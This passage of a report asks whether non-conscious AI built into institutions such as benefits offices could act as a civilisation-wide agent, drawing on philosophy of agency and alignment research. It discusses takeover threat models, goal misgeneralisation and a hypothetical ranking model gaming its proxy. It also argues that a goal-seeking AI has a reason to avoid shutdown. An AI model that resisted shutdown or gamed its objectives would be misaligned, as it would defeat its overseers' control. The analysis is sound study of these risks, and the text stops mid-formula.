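# Can AI without consciousness, built into institutions, act as an agent with goals of its own at the scale of a civilisation?

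## The claim and its five premises

This report's question comes from a claim about catastrophic risk. The claim is that once firms, governments and markets depend on AI systems that experience nothing, those systems could steer a whole society towards outcomes that nobody chose, much as an agent pursues a goal. The claim draws on economics, AI safety research and the philosophy of agency, and people in all three fields disagree about parts of it.

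The institutions in question are often ordinary. In Nevada, people who lose their jobs apply to a state agency for unemployment benefits, and they can appeal its decision to an official called a referee. In March 2026 the agency was rolling out a Google-run AI tool to process these appeals, at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press story in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The tool drafts a ruling, and a referee has to sign it. According to the local news site Carson Now, the contract sets a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge the decision correct nine times out of ten. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some documents. The agency says it has fixed these faults.

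Elsewhere in the benefits system, AI affects the order in which staff handle claims. The US Social Security Administration (2024) listed in its AI inventory a predictive model that screens new disability claims for those that staff will very probably approve and whose medical evidence is easy to get, so that staff can take them early. The model bases its scores on forms that millions of past applicants filled in, and the agency routinely refits it to recent claims. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined.

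A single benefits office might use both kinds of tool, along with a third that compiles the weekly figures managers use to judge how the office is doing. The office is an institution, meaning an organisation whose roles and rules outlast the people in it. The program that ranks the claims is an AI model, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by hand. The program that drafts rulings is closer to an AI agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt. They are usually built from a language model and a "harness", the code that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and passes the results back. This engineering definition leaves open whether the system has goals in any sense that a philosopher would accept.

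Each of these systems has an objective, the quantity that its training or instructions push it to improve. The office wants to pay the right people promptly. That is hard to measure, so the systems optimise a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as the share of appeals closed within thirty days. Nevada's 90% is also a proxy, because it measures agreement with state workers, and busy workers may agree too easily. A feedback loop forms when a system's output comes back to it as input. If the ranking model puts simple claims first, staff close more of them, the records fill up with them, and the next version of the model learns from those records.

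The software in this office does not need to feel anything. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, means that there is something it is like to be a system, as there is something it is like to feel pain or see red. A referee who reads a sad file has experience, and the argument assumes that the ranking model does not. The argument mainly concerns embedded AI, meaning AI that an institution's routine decisions depend on, so that the office could not quickly go back to paper. It applies much less to tools that someone consults now and then.

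### The argument

The claim is easier to test when each step is stated separately. The five premises below are this report's reconstruction, and none of the writers named in this section has put the claim in quite this form.

1. Agency does not require experience.
2. A system can have a de facto goal that nobody gave it.
3. Firms and states, and perhaps markets, already pursue goals without experience.
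4. Optimisation pressure, access and time let embedded AI steer institutions.
5. These influences cohere enough to count as one agent at the scale of a civilisation.

If all of this holds, AI without consciousness could be a civilisational agent, meaning a single agent that acts through many institutions and shapes the direction of a whole society.

Premise 1 is meant to answer the obvious objection that a program that feels nothing cannot want anything. Several accounts of agency leave out experience. For instance, *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven basic capacities, from representation to autonomy, none of which is a feeling.

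A de facto goal is an outcome that a system pursues in its behaviour, whether or not anyone chose it. To pursue an outcome, the system must return to it after a disturbance (persistence) and reach it by another route when someone blocks the first (plasticity). Suppose that claimants with several past employers wait longest in the imagined office, that many of them give up, and that the software counts an abandoned appeal as a closed one. The figures improve, but nobody wanted this to happen, and so far it is only a side effect. Now suppose a manager notices and stops the model from using the number of employers, but a few months later the same people are back at the bottom of the queue because the model now relies on the thickness of their files. Discouraging these claimants then starts to look like a goal, although one could equally say that the goal is to close files and that discouraging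 claimants is the means.

Premise 3 supplies a precedent in states and corporations, which the political theorist David Runciman, among others, treats as artificial agents. If a firm can pursue a goal with no experience of its own, then lacking experience doesn't in principle prevent an AI from doing the same. But firms consist of people, who have feelings, so a critic can reply that when a firm seems to want something, its staff are doing the wanting.

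Premise 4 moves the argument from what is possible to what happens in working institutions. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or competition favours whatever scores better on an objective. Access is how far a system's outputs change the world, through permissions, data, money, or people who follow its advice. Time matters because know-how is lost as the staff who could run the queue by hand retire, and because each new procedure relies on the software.

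Premise 5 is the boldest. A thousand offices using software from a dozen suppliers may push in different directions, with no common goal behind their combined effect. For their influences to cohere, something has to align them, perhaps the same few underlying models or the same pressure everywhere to cut costs. Coherence matters in practice because an agent that is blocked in one place can pursue its goal elsewhere. If a civilisational agent existed, it might undo a reform of the benefits offices by acting through the banks or the courts, which mere drift within the benefits offices could not do.

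The argument needs every premise except premise 3, which only makes the rest more believable. A reader who accepts everything except premise 5 still has a lot to worry about, because many institutions would each be sliding towards an outcome that nobody chose, with no single agent behind them.

### Two other claims

People often hear all this as a prediction that AI will become conscious. It is no such prediction, and a discovery that some model does have experience would hardly affect the argument, because the queue in the benefits office would move exactly as before. (It would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat the model.)

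The published position closest to this claim is in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which argues that certain advanced AI systems already function as "de facto centers of power". It proposes that law and policy treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The paper calls this a functional claim that doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious or have moral status, and cites systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with very little human involvement. This position covers much of premise 4 but falls well short of premise 5, because it describes a class of powerful systems to be limited by checks and balances, and such a class is not in itself an agent.

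People also confuse the claim about embedded AI with the story in which one rogue system breaks out and seizes power. The best-known version is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that aims only to make paperclips and ends up turning everything within reach into them. That story requires a system far more capable than its makers, and usually a moment when they lose control of it. The claim about embedded AI requires neither. Managers buy each system on purpose, and each one does roughly what the supplier promised. The remedies also differ. A reliable off switch would help greatly against a rogue system, but the benefits office can already switch its system off, and doing so would stop the benefits. Both risks may be real, and a rogue system could probably seize power more easily in a society full of embedded AI.

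### From the artificial man to slow AI

People compared institutions to machines long before computers existed. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", with sovereignty for a soul, officials for joints, and reward and punishment for nerves. He argued that engines that move themselves by springs and wheels have a kind of artificial life, and that human skill can go further and make a state. But the people who made this artificial man gave it its purpose, which was to protect them, so Hobbes gives little help with premise 2.

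Samuel Butler came closer in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, and again in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler suggested, perhaps half in jest, that machines evolve and that people breed them, because people with better machines do better in life. *Erewhon* answers the objection that a steam engine cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees either. On this view, competition among owners is enough to make machines advance, even if the machines have no will of their own, and this competition is already something like optimisation pressure.

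Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), brought the idea back to organisations. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, they are parts of a machine, and it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. He also took up a French reviewer's worry about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, and thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to control the rest. This is still an objection to the whole claim, since the goals may simply be those of the machine's owners. Ten years later, in an article on automation in *Science*, Wiener warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, which is now called the problem of proxy objectives.

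The explicit comparison of companies to AI is more recent. In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that whatever a company sells, it has an implicit goal of generating revenue, because without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Its employees, and eventually its chief executive, can be replaced like cells in a body. Stross teased Elon Musk for fearing the paperclip maximiser, a "brain in a box", while owning several companies that maximise batteries, rockets and solar panels. The writer Ted Chiang holds a similar view, according to Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017).

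As an argument, the joke has a gap. Bankruptcy explains why the surviving companies make money, but it doesn't show that a particular company would find a new source of revenue if someone cut off the old one, which a de facto goal requires. Stross does say that companies sometimes change their surroundings until they make money anyway, but he supports this with anecdotes.

### How widely institutions use AI

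Stross's corporations ran on people for most of their history, but businesses increasingly use AI as well. In the US Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses said they had used AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October, averaged over six rounds. In finance and insurance, the sector that includes lenders, the rate was 33.9% in early May, when the national rate was just under 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

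Governments use AI too. The US federal inventory published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Some of the growth since 2024 comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which NASA attributed to a reporting change that brought in research projects (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The inventory excludes the Defense Department, which had 378 uses as of February 2026 (Government Accountability Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

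These figures measure use, but premise 4 is about embedding. The Census survey counts a shop that tried a chatbot once for its advertising the same as a bank that scores every loan with AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of the firms were using AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and their own use averaged an hour and a half a week. On that evidence, most firms at the start of 2026 could still have quickly gone back to the previous year's software.

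In the federal inventory, agencies must mark a use as "high-impact" when AI is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences, and they marked 12% of the 2025 entries that way. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be really hard to determine whether AI is a principal basis when the system informs a person who then decides. Nevada's referees are in that position. They have to sign every ruling, and how much they still decide will depend on how closely they read the draft.

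## Whether an agent needs experience

A Nevada referee and the tool that drafts the ruling both influence the decision, but only the referee can feel anything about it. According to premise 1, the tool could still be an agent. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "agent".

### Definitions that leave experience out

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something that has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it wants things to be, and that can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants to drink tea, so they go to the kitchen. The belief and the desire explain the walk equally well whether or not wanting tea feels like anything. A state counts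 as motivational because the rest of the system works towards whatever it encodes.

Daniel Dennett, whose work List draws on, proposed a test instead. For him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, where taking that stance means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A person easily passes the test, but a volcano fails because we can predict it better using physics than by treating it as if it had desires. Experience plays no part here either, since the test depends only on how well the predictions turn out.

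Dennett and List disagree about what successful prediction shows. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency and holds that an agent must meet the three conditions. On List's account, an observer could therefore mistake a chatbot for an agent because it seemed to want something for hours, even though there was no stable state behind the appearance.

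Most philosophers start from human action when they explain agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory on which an action is intentional because the agent's mental states cause it. It adds that some beings seem to show genuine agency without being capable of intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from the human case makes these simpler kinds of agency hard to explain. Human action also comes with conscious experience, so we can't tell from the human case alone whether experience contributes to agency.

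List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that agency and consciousness should be defined separately. Observers can study agency from outside, by looking at what a system does and what explains it, whereas consciousness exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. List supports the separation with two imaginary cases. A philosophical zombie behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, while a passive "experience machine" has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. If both cases are coherent, neither agency nor consciousness guarantees the other, and it is a fact about biology that humans and other complex animals tend to have both. List acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, but replies that definitions should be "thin", with few built-in assumptions, so that a theory of agency doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

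That is a reason for choosing a vocabulary, but it doesn't refute philosophers who think that beliefs need consciousness. They will say that List's first condition already requires it. The thin definition is still useful in practice, because the rest of the argument about embedded AI is about systems that track their surroundings, have a target and act to reach it. If people reserved the word "agent" for things with experience, they would need another word for these systems.

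### Consciousness or life as a condition

Other philosophers object that thin definitions leave out what makes a belief a belief. A belief is about something, a feature called intentionality. A road sign is also about the town ahead, but only because people read it that way. John Searle argued that a computer's states are like the sign because any meaning they have comes from the people who use them.

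Searle argued in the early 1990s that a state that could never become conscious is not a real desire. Wanting water and wanting H2O are different desires, although the same glass satisfies both. Searle holds that facts about a creature's behaviour or nerve cells cannot determine which of the two it has, and that only the way things seem to the creature can. On his view, a machine whose states could never become conscious only behaves as if it wanted things.

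Terence Horgan and John Tienson reached a similar view in 2002 by another route. They imagined a being whose experience matches a person's exactly but whose surroundings are different, such as a brain in a vat. Its thoughts would still present a world of tables and trees, so they concluded that experience alone is enough for one kind of aboutness, which they took to be the basic kind. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), agreed that aboutness begins in experience but allowed that unconscious states can have it in a derived form, when an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, draws attention to the feeling of acting. Someone who struggles through a hard problem has a sense of "mineness", of having started the action and having to live with the result.

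Functionalists reply that what makes a state a belief or a desire is what causes it and what it causes. They can answer Searle that fine differences between desires show up in behaviour across enough situations. Someone who wants water but has never heard of H2O will walk past a bottle labelled only with the formula. In the imagined benefits office, a model that goes by the number of past employers and one that goes by the thickness of the file will rank most claims alike, but they will disagree about a claimant with one employer and a very thick file. Some cases will stay undecided, which functionalists can accept because people's desires are sometimes indefinite too.

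Even if Horgan and Tienson are right that experience is enough for one kind of aboutness, it might not be necessary for every kind. Kriegel's view poses little challenge here, because it allows a machine's states to be about things as long as a good interpreter would say they are, which is close to Dennett's test. The feeling that Das describes may accompany an action without producing it, since a driver can change gear without noticing.

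Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, add two replies. The first is that if advanced aliens made contact, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without being sure they were conscious. The second is that someone could act purely out of duty, with no pleasure in it, which counts against the theory that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it. The alien case probably wouldn't persuade Searle, who could say that people would withdraw the word "belief" if the aliens turned out to feel nothing. But it does show that people ordinarily use the word without waiting for proof of consciousness.

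Other critics tie agency to self-maintenance. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. They concluded from minimal models of living things that an agent adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep it in existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies, because it will die if it keeps going the wrong way. A thermostat doesn't, because people choose its target temperature and it lasts just as long if the room stays cold. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a line from self-maintaining protocells, the simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

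This view conflicts with premise 1 less than it seems to. Hardly anyone thinks that a protocell feels anything, so if a protocell is an agent, agency doesn't need experience. The view does threaten the step from agency in general to agency in software. Functionalists reply that where a goal came from makes no difference to how a system pursues it. A guard dog also gets its target from its trainer, and it still gets round an obstacle to reach the burglar. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that their definition isn't restricted to living organisms, so software might meet it one day. Suppose that the office renews its ranking model only while the figures are good, and that the model's rankings make them good. The model's activity then helps to keep the model running. A defender of the view could answer that the office sustains the model, and that the model doesn't regulate anything in order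 to keep itself running. For present software, this seems right.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's biological naturalism is a theory of consciousness, so it does not place him among these critics, though his recent papers stress biology. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) describes the theory as denying that a neural network running on conventional silicon hardware could be conscious, and counts Seth among those who treat intelligence and consciousness as separate. If Seth is right, AI built into institutions has no experience, but the claim that such AI could act as an agent already assumes this.

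### Whether present AI has mental states

Some critics doubt that existing AI systems are agents, without addressing whether every agent needs experience. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers commonly explain an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and capacity to act for reasons. They write that AI agents "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed", and so seem to lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency.

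Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this on a language agent, a language model connected to software that gives it a memory and has it make plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory and keeps a record of what it observes. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into the plan.

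Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the main theories of belief and desire. On some theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner had that disposition. On Dennett's theory, the planner qualifies because its many conversations have little in common apart from the party. Jerry Fodor required inner representations that have meaning and cause behaviour, and the planner's memory holds English sentences that do both. The case is weaker on theories that include experience in belief or desire, and on psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in human psychology and might exclude anything built very differently. Eric Schwitzgebel, who includes felt dispositions in belief, would treat a language agent without experience as a borderline case.

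Saying that AI is "not known to have" mental states is fair if it means that philosophers haven't agreed on a theory, but we can't conclude from it that such states are absent. A language model trained only to predict text might form beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times.

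A map inside the system satisfies only the first of List's conditions. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, ties agency to adapting robustly across many environments in pursuit of coherent goals. By that standard, language models had a weakness, because irrelevant features of a prompt could change what they did. Ward adds that training a model with rewards and giving it tools through software can make it pursue goals more effectively over longer periods. Engineers can test whether a system meets this standard, and the answer will vary by system and by year.

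### Four test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on four simple examples. The verdicts on the zombie assume that zombies are possible, which Dennett denied.

| What makes an agent | Thermostat | Chess program | Zombie | Language-model agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The three conditions, where agency explains clearly more than mechanism does | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if its states are stable |
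| Aboutness that comes from consciousness | No | No | No | No, or only second-hand |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | Yes | No, as people build them now |

Almost everyone agrees, at least on reflection, that a thermostat doesn't really have beliefs or desires. Van Duijn and colleagues note that saying it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer gives a workable model of the device without any evidence of an inner life. Some AI textbooks count it as a very simple agent. But we can predict everything it will do from a description of the switch and the sensor, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

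People who otherwise agree differ over whether a chess program has goals. Dennett introduced the intentional stance in 1971 with the example of a chess-playing computer, whose opponent does better by asking which move would be best for the computer than by tracing its circuits. List thinks the program can be explained equally well as a fixed rule that leads from each board position to the next, with no mention of choice. In a footnote, however, List acknowledges the possible objection that this description may still involve a goal if the rule can only be stated using the program's own scoring function.

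The benefits office's ranking model is much more like a chess program than a person, because it has one narrow task and one score to improve. On List's stricter test, the model is probably not an agent by itself, but the tool that drafts rulings might be one if it keeps a memory and plans its steps.

The zombie case shows that the two kinds of critic disagree with each other as much as with the functionalists. A zombie eats, heals and keeps itself alive, so it counts as an agent on the self-maintenance view. Searle would deny that it is one, because it isn't conscious. Both kinds of critic deny that the language-model agent is a real agent, but for unrelated reasons, so an engineer who met one objection would still face the other.

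### Whether the dispute changes the risk

Even if Searle is right and only the staff of the benefits office have goals in the full sense, claimants with several past employers still end up at the bottom of the queue after the manager's fix. The software's persistence and plasticity cause this harm, whichever theory of meaning is correct. Replacing "has a goal" with "behaves as if it had a goal" throughout the rest of the argument would leave every prediction unchanged.

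Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, but they still argue that the risks to people rise with a system's autonomy. They divide autonomy into five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. At each level they ask whether the person or the system is in control, which they can answer without deciding whether the system has a mind.

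VanRullen argues that existential risk depends on intelligence, not consciousness. If a magic wand made an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence, the system would have the same abilities as before, and it is hard to see why that should endanger humanity. VanRullen also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program will also create a conscious machine gives that person no reason to change the prediction.

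VanRullen's argument concerns a system that could wipe out humanity, so it ties risk to very high intelligence. It applies poorly to AI embedded in institutions, where a fairly simple ranking model can do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more applicable because it covers systems with limited abilities that can become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical role. The paper's definitions of capability and agency don't require consciousness either.

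VanRullen discusses two ways consciousness could matter. A conscious AI might feel empathy and so avoid hurting people, in which case an AI without consciousness would be more likely to hurt them. Or some abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, might depend on consciousness, in which case AI without it would eventually reach a limit. That limit would weaken premise 4 only if it were very low, because software already sorts claims and drafts rulings.

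The best argument that AI is safer if it experiences nothing comes from Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. Hoel wants engineers to design networks to which no plausible theory of consciousness could apply. An AI with good grounds to believe that it experiences nothing would have no self-centred reason to resist being shut down or changed. It couldn't appeal to its own welfare to justify seeking power, and neither it nor its human admirers could regard it as a worthy successor to humanity. Hoel accepts that other dangers would remain, including deception, misuse, and an AI that resists shutdown for some greater good.

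This may well be right about systems that reason about their own moral status, but the ranking model isn't one of them. Concern for itself is also only one reason a system might have to stay switched on. A system that aims to close files can't close any while it is off, so a capable enough version has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever it believes about its inner life.

### Punishment, guilt and responsibility

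The absence of experience changes what people can do about a system that causes harm. Punishment deters people partly because it hurts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger lists the capacity for conscious experience as one of four conditions for suffering. A system without that capacity can't suffer under a penalty or dread one beforehand. Engineers can still train it to avoid an outcome by giving that outcome a low score. But the score covers only what somebody thought to measure, whereas an official afraid of prison may avoid anything that looks questionable.

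Guilt can stop people even when nobody is checking. A referee may find it hard to sign the twentieth refusal of the day when the claimant is plainly in trouble, and may ring a supervisor instead. Software that drafts the same refusal feels no such reluctance. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without the capacity for empathy "sociopaths" and wants to give them consciousness for that reason. VanRullen is more cautious, noting that humans have empathy and have still produced nuclear proliferation and global warming.

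A system that feels no guilt might still act on moral judgments. List distinguishes intentional agents, which have beliefs and goals and act on them, from moral agents, which can also judge whether their choices are right or wrong and respond to that judgment. Non-human animals may be intentional agents, but they aren't moral agents, and people don't hold them responsible. To be fit to bear responsibility, a moral agent must also have the information it needs to judge its choices, and have control over them. None of these conditions requires experience. List suggests that engineers could try to build moral agents by programming in moral rules or by training systems on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but training on examples may come closer to human judgment.

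Whether an agent needs experience to have moral standing is a separate question. List proposes that only beings with experience, or at least the potential for it, can have rights for their own sake. Other things can have rights because those rights are useful to people, such as a university's right to sign contracts. On this view, the office wrongs nobody when it deletes its ranking model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree. On a popular theory of wellbeing, a being's life goes well when its desires are fulfilled, so if a language agent has desires, its life can go well or badly even if it feels nothing. If their argument is right, the party planner has some claim on people's concern. Whether the ranking model does too depends on whether it has desires, and the verdict on the chess program suggests that it doesn't.

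List describes a responsibility gap that arises when an AI system does something a human would be blamed for, even though everyone involved took reasonable care. To close it, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility. Assets or insurance would cover fines and compensation. Where nobody can build a moral agent, List suggests strict liability, as in the food industry, so that owners or operators pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Transferring responsibility to people or firms puts the penalty on someone who has something to lose, and it stops firms from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

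It can also penalise the wrong person. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, and that it is unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for actions the officer had no control over. Nevada's referees could be in a similar position if they sign more drafts than they can read. Making the agency or its supplier strictly liable would be fairer to the referees and would give both organisations a reason to test the tool properly.

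Even then, liability depends on someone noticing a harm and tracing it to a system. A claimant who gives up after months of waiting has no ruling to show a lawyer, as they would if they had lost an appeal because the tool cited the wrong law. They have only an abandoned file, which the software records as closed.

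## What it takes to have a goal that nobody chose

Premise 2 requires the software to have a goal of its own, and recording an abandoned file as closed isn't enough to give it one. People use "goal" for at least five different things, so we can't test the premise until we specify which meaning it uses.

| What "goal" can mean | In the imagined benefits office | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | Paying the right people promptly | Ask the managers and read the law |
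| The proxy objective | The share of appeals closed within thirty days | Read the contract or the training code |
| What the trained model has learned to pursue | Perhaps putting thin files first | Try unusual cases, or examine the model's internals |
| What its behaviour reveals | Closed files, by whatever route | Disturb the system and see what it returns to |
| The function that a feature was selected for | Whatever led the office to keep this version | Look at the history of versions and renewals |

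Somebody always chose the owner's aim and the proxy objective, so premise 2 has to be about learned goals, revealed goals and selected functions.

A learned goal can differ from the proxy even when training seems to have gone perfectly. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level, and rewarded the program only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to run right, which nobody had asked for, and nobody could have noticed this while the coin stayed where it was.

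The idea of a selected function comes from the philosophy of biology. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is its function. This account doesn't require a designer, so it suits premise 2 well. Suppose managers renew whichever version of the ranking model has the best figures, and one version has the best figures because it makes claimants give up. Discouraging claimants is then part of the reason the office still uses that version.

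In 1976 Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A gas hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who would have fixed it. The leak persists because it knocked the scientist out, so Wright's formula absurdly implies that doing so is the leak's function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory avoids this by requiring a history of copying. A heart's function is what earlier hearts did that led to more hearts like them, but the leak wasn't copied from earlier leaks. Software usually has such a history, since each version descends from one that somebody decided to keep. But a selected function only explains why a feature survived. A deformed heart has the function of pumping even if it can't pump, and frozen software may do nothing to restore an outcome when conditions change.

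### A river, a thermostat and a missile

Other writers looked for goals in behaviour instead. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff described responses that match disturbances, so that the same outcome follows across a range of circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel wrote of persistence and plasticity. The biologist Daniel McShea has since used the same two concepts, and he treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

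A river seems to have both, though its water only runs downhill. If a landslide blocks it, the water finds another way down, and most rivers reach the sea wherever they rise. The Jordan, however, ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the correcting process be able to vary independently of the disturbance. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl fails this condition, because the correction is just a consequence of where the push left it.

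A thermostat has a separate correcting process. If someone opens a window, the thermostat turns on the heating until the room is back at twenty degrees, so it has persistence. It has hardly any plasticity, because if the boiler breaks it has no other way to warm the room.

A heat-seeking missile has much more of both. It corrects its course after a gust, follows an aircraft through a turn and can reach it from many directions. Its designers wanted it to hit aircraft, but it may also chase a flare that the pilot drops. This suggests that its de facto goal is to hit the hottest thing in view, so even this fairly simple machine has a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended.

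McShea also argues that goal-directed things get their direction from something larger around them, as the missile does from the heat of its target. This fits embedded AI rather well. The weekly figures and the renewal decisions can keep pushing a ranking model back towards discouraging people, even if nothing inside the model is aimed at that.

In the imagined office, the manager's fix was a small test of this kind, and the long waits came back. One recovery is weak evidence, because claimants with several past employers tend to have thick files, and almost any retrained model would have learned that link. If the waits came back several times, by routes with little in common, that would be much harder to explain as a side effect.

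### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, said that the purpose of a system is what it does, a slogan often abbreviated to POSIWID. *Systems* (2024), by the technologist Anil Dash, recommends that we start by assuming a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. If the slogan were simply true, every side effect would be a purpose, and premise 2 would need no testing.

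In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the slogan leaves no room for failures and side effects. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is transport. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients isn't trying to cure only two-thirds. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander proposed judging a claimed purpose by whether it predicts what the system will do. If the hospital were on course to cure 70% next year, nobody there would try to lower the rate to 66%, so "cure as many as possible" predicts what the hospital does and "cure 66%" doesn't.

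Readers defended the slogan in several ways. Charles Lehman preferred a negative version, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied that Iran's intelligence agency keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet anyone who assumes that stopping it is the agency's purpose will predict the agency's behaviour better than someone who doesn't. Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether the system would readily switch to doing the good without the bad. Alexander found this interesting but thought it fails when the people inside the system disagree, as when a charity's board would gladly stop paying the chief executive but the chief executive wants to keep the salary.

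Jared Peterson gave the best defence of judging a system's purpose by its behaviour. He quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows: "Purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals." Meadows recommended watching a system for a while before deducing its purpose, and Peterson added that some systems adapt when people push against them and carry on towards the same result. Alexander agreed that this approach makes sense for a system that nobody designed and that contains no humans.

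That restriction seems too narrow. Alexander's prediction test works just as well on systems with people inside them, and what Peterson described is persistence and plasticity. Alexander is right about how people usually use the slogan, since a single bad result is weak evidence of what a system would do to keep getting it.

Alexander also warns against defining a system so broadly that it includes groups working against each other. In San Francisco, some groups try to build homeless shelters while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness lasts longer. Treating them all as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes it harder to predict what either side will do.

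### Putting a number on a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Suppose the mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time, and the other way 20% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

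1. Pick a candidate goal and put values on the outcomes, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every rate of success that a mouse could have, build a model of a mouse that succeeds at that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, which keeps other assumptions out of the model.
3. Choose whichever of these models best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.
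4. Take the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each thing the mouse did, average the results, and subtract the same average for pure guesswork.

For a single decision, this gives:

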